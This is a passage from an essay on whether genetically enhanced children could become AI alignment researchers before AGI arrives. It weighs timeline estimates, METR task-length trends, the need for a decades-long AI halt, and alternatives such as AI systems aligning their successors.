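The most useful evidence would be a count of how AI researchers of different ability divide between safety and capabilities, but nobody seems to have made one. If, for example, 5% of researchers with an IQ of 130 worked on safety and 20% of those with an IQ of 160 did, enhancement would probably shift the balance towards safety.

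### Would the children grow up in time?

Riccardo Zucco, another commenter on the forum post, estimated that an enhanced child would take 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. TsviBT preferred 15 to 20, since von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at around 20. But methods strong enough to produce large gains don't exist yet, and one estimate in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that they might take five to ten years to develop with $200 million to $1 billion of funding. Together, these estimates add up to 20 to 35 years, so the first such researchers would start work between the late 2040s and about 2060.

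A more cautious commenter guessed 50 years, because doctors would want to see one slightly modified generation grow up healthy before attempting anything stronger. The same commenter expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that.

AI is improving much faster than children grow up. The AI evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. From 2019 to early 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since. If models can now manage 27-hour tasks and the length doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months and a 40-year career in about three and a half years. An enhanced baby born today would then be three, or six if each doubling took seven months. The trend may well slow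 down, and succeeding half the time at software tasks is not the same as doing everything a scientist does. But the trend would have to slow enormously for enhanced children to grow up first.

Raising adults' intelligence would avoid the wait for children to grow up. TsviBT is interested in ways to do this but considers them speculative, hard to accelerate and in some cases dangerous. Geneticists can compare living people who carry different variants, but nobody has similar evidence about how a new brain drug or implant would affect intelligence.

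TsviBT thinks starting sooner is worthwhile even for someone who expects AGI soon. Suppose a programme could deliver enhanced researchers in 40 years instead of 50. Speeding it up helps only if AGI would otherwise arrive in the ten years between. If the chance of that is 5%, and enhanced people would prevent disaster one time in five, the faster programme lowers the chance of disaster by 5% × 20%, or one percentage point. TsviBT's own estimate is about that size. One percentage point is a lot when the risk is extinction, but the same money might achieve more if spent on slowing AI down.

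### A halt that has to last for decades

The usual answer to the problem of timing is that the plan was always to stop or slow AI while people work on enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI development first. *The Problem*, an essay predicting that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, also calls for aggressive government action. TsviBT calls a pause or slowdown the top priority but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". A ban may not last forever, so somebody has to use the time it provides to make the world safe without one.

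This makes the plan consistent but dependent on a treaty that doesn't exist. Without a halt, the children would probably arrive too late. Governments would have to maintain the halt for 20 to 35 years, or for about a century if they raised intelligence by two standard deviations per generation until they reached +7 SD. That is conceivable, since nuclear treaties have lasted for decades. But governments would have more reason to break an AI treaty, because AI might cure diseases and make its owners rich. A world that could keep such a treaty would also already have much of the strategic competence that Dai thinks the world lacks.

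Enhancement could also undermine the halt. Governments can limit large data centres, but the reader who commented on Dai's 2025 post thinks superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power, so a halt would only delay it. Suppose that, under a halt, unauthorised researchers would need 60 years to learn how to build a dangerous AI on ordinary computers. If enhanced people grow up in year 25 and some of them triple the speed of that work, it would take about 12 more years instead of 35. The other enhanced people would have that long to solve alignment or find a way to strengthen the halt.

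Advocates could reply that without enhanced people the world would reach year 60 with no solution. This reply is reasonable if they are right that today's researchers can't solve alignment. But if ordinary researchers could solve it in 40 years, enhanced people would bring the danger forward to year 37, before the solution was ready, unless they also sped up alignment research enough to solve it by then.

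Some people think neither a halt nor enhancement is necessary. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems could replace the most trustworthy human researchers and then align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next one, so no system would have to align one vastly more intelligent than itself. Zucco proposed building a safe AI first and using it to develop enhancement. Both ideas require people to make the first AI trustworthy and to know that they have succeeded, which Yudkowsky and Soares think no one alive can do.

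TsviBT has become pessimistic about alignment even with enhanced researchers, and is unsure whether solving it would be their main contribution. Some of them might instead find another way to make the world safe, such as working out how to persuade people not to build AGI. That would depend less on mathematical ability and more on the strategic competence that Dai doubts enhancement would provide.
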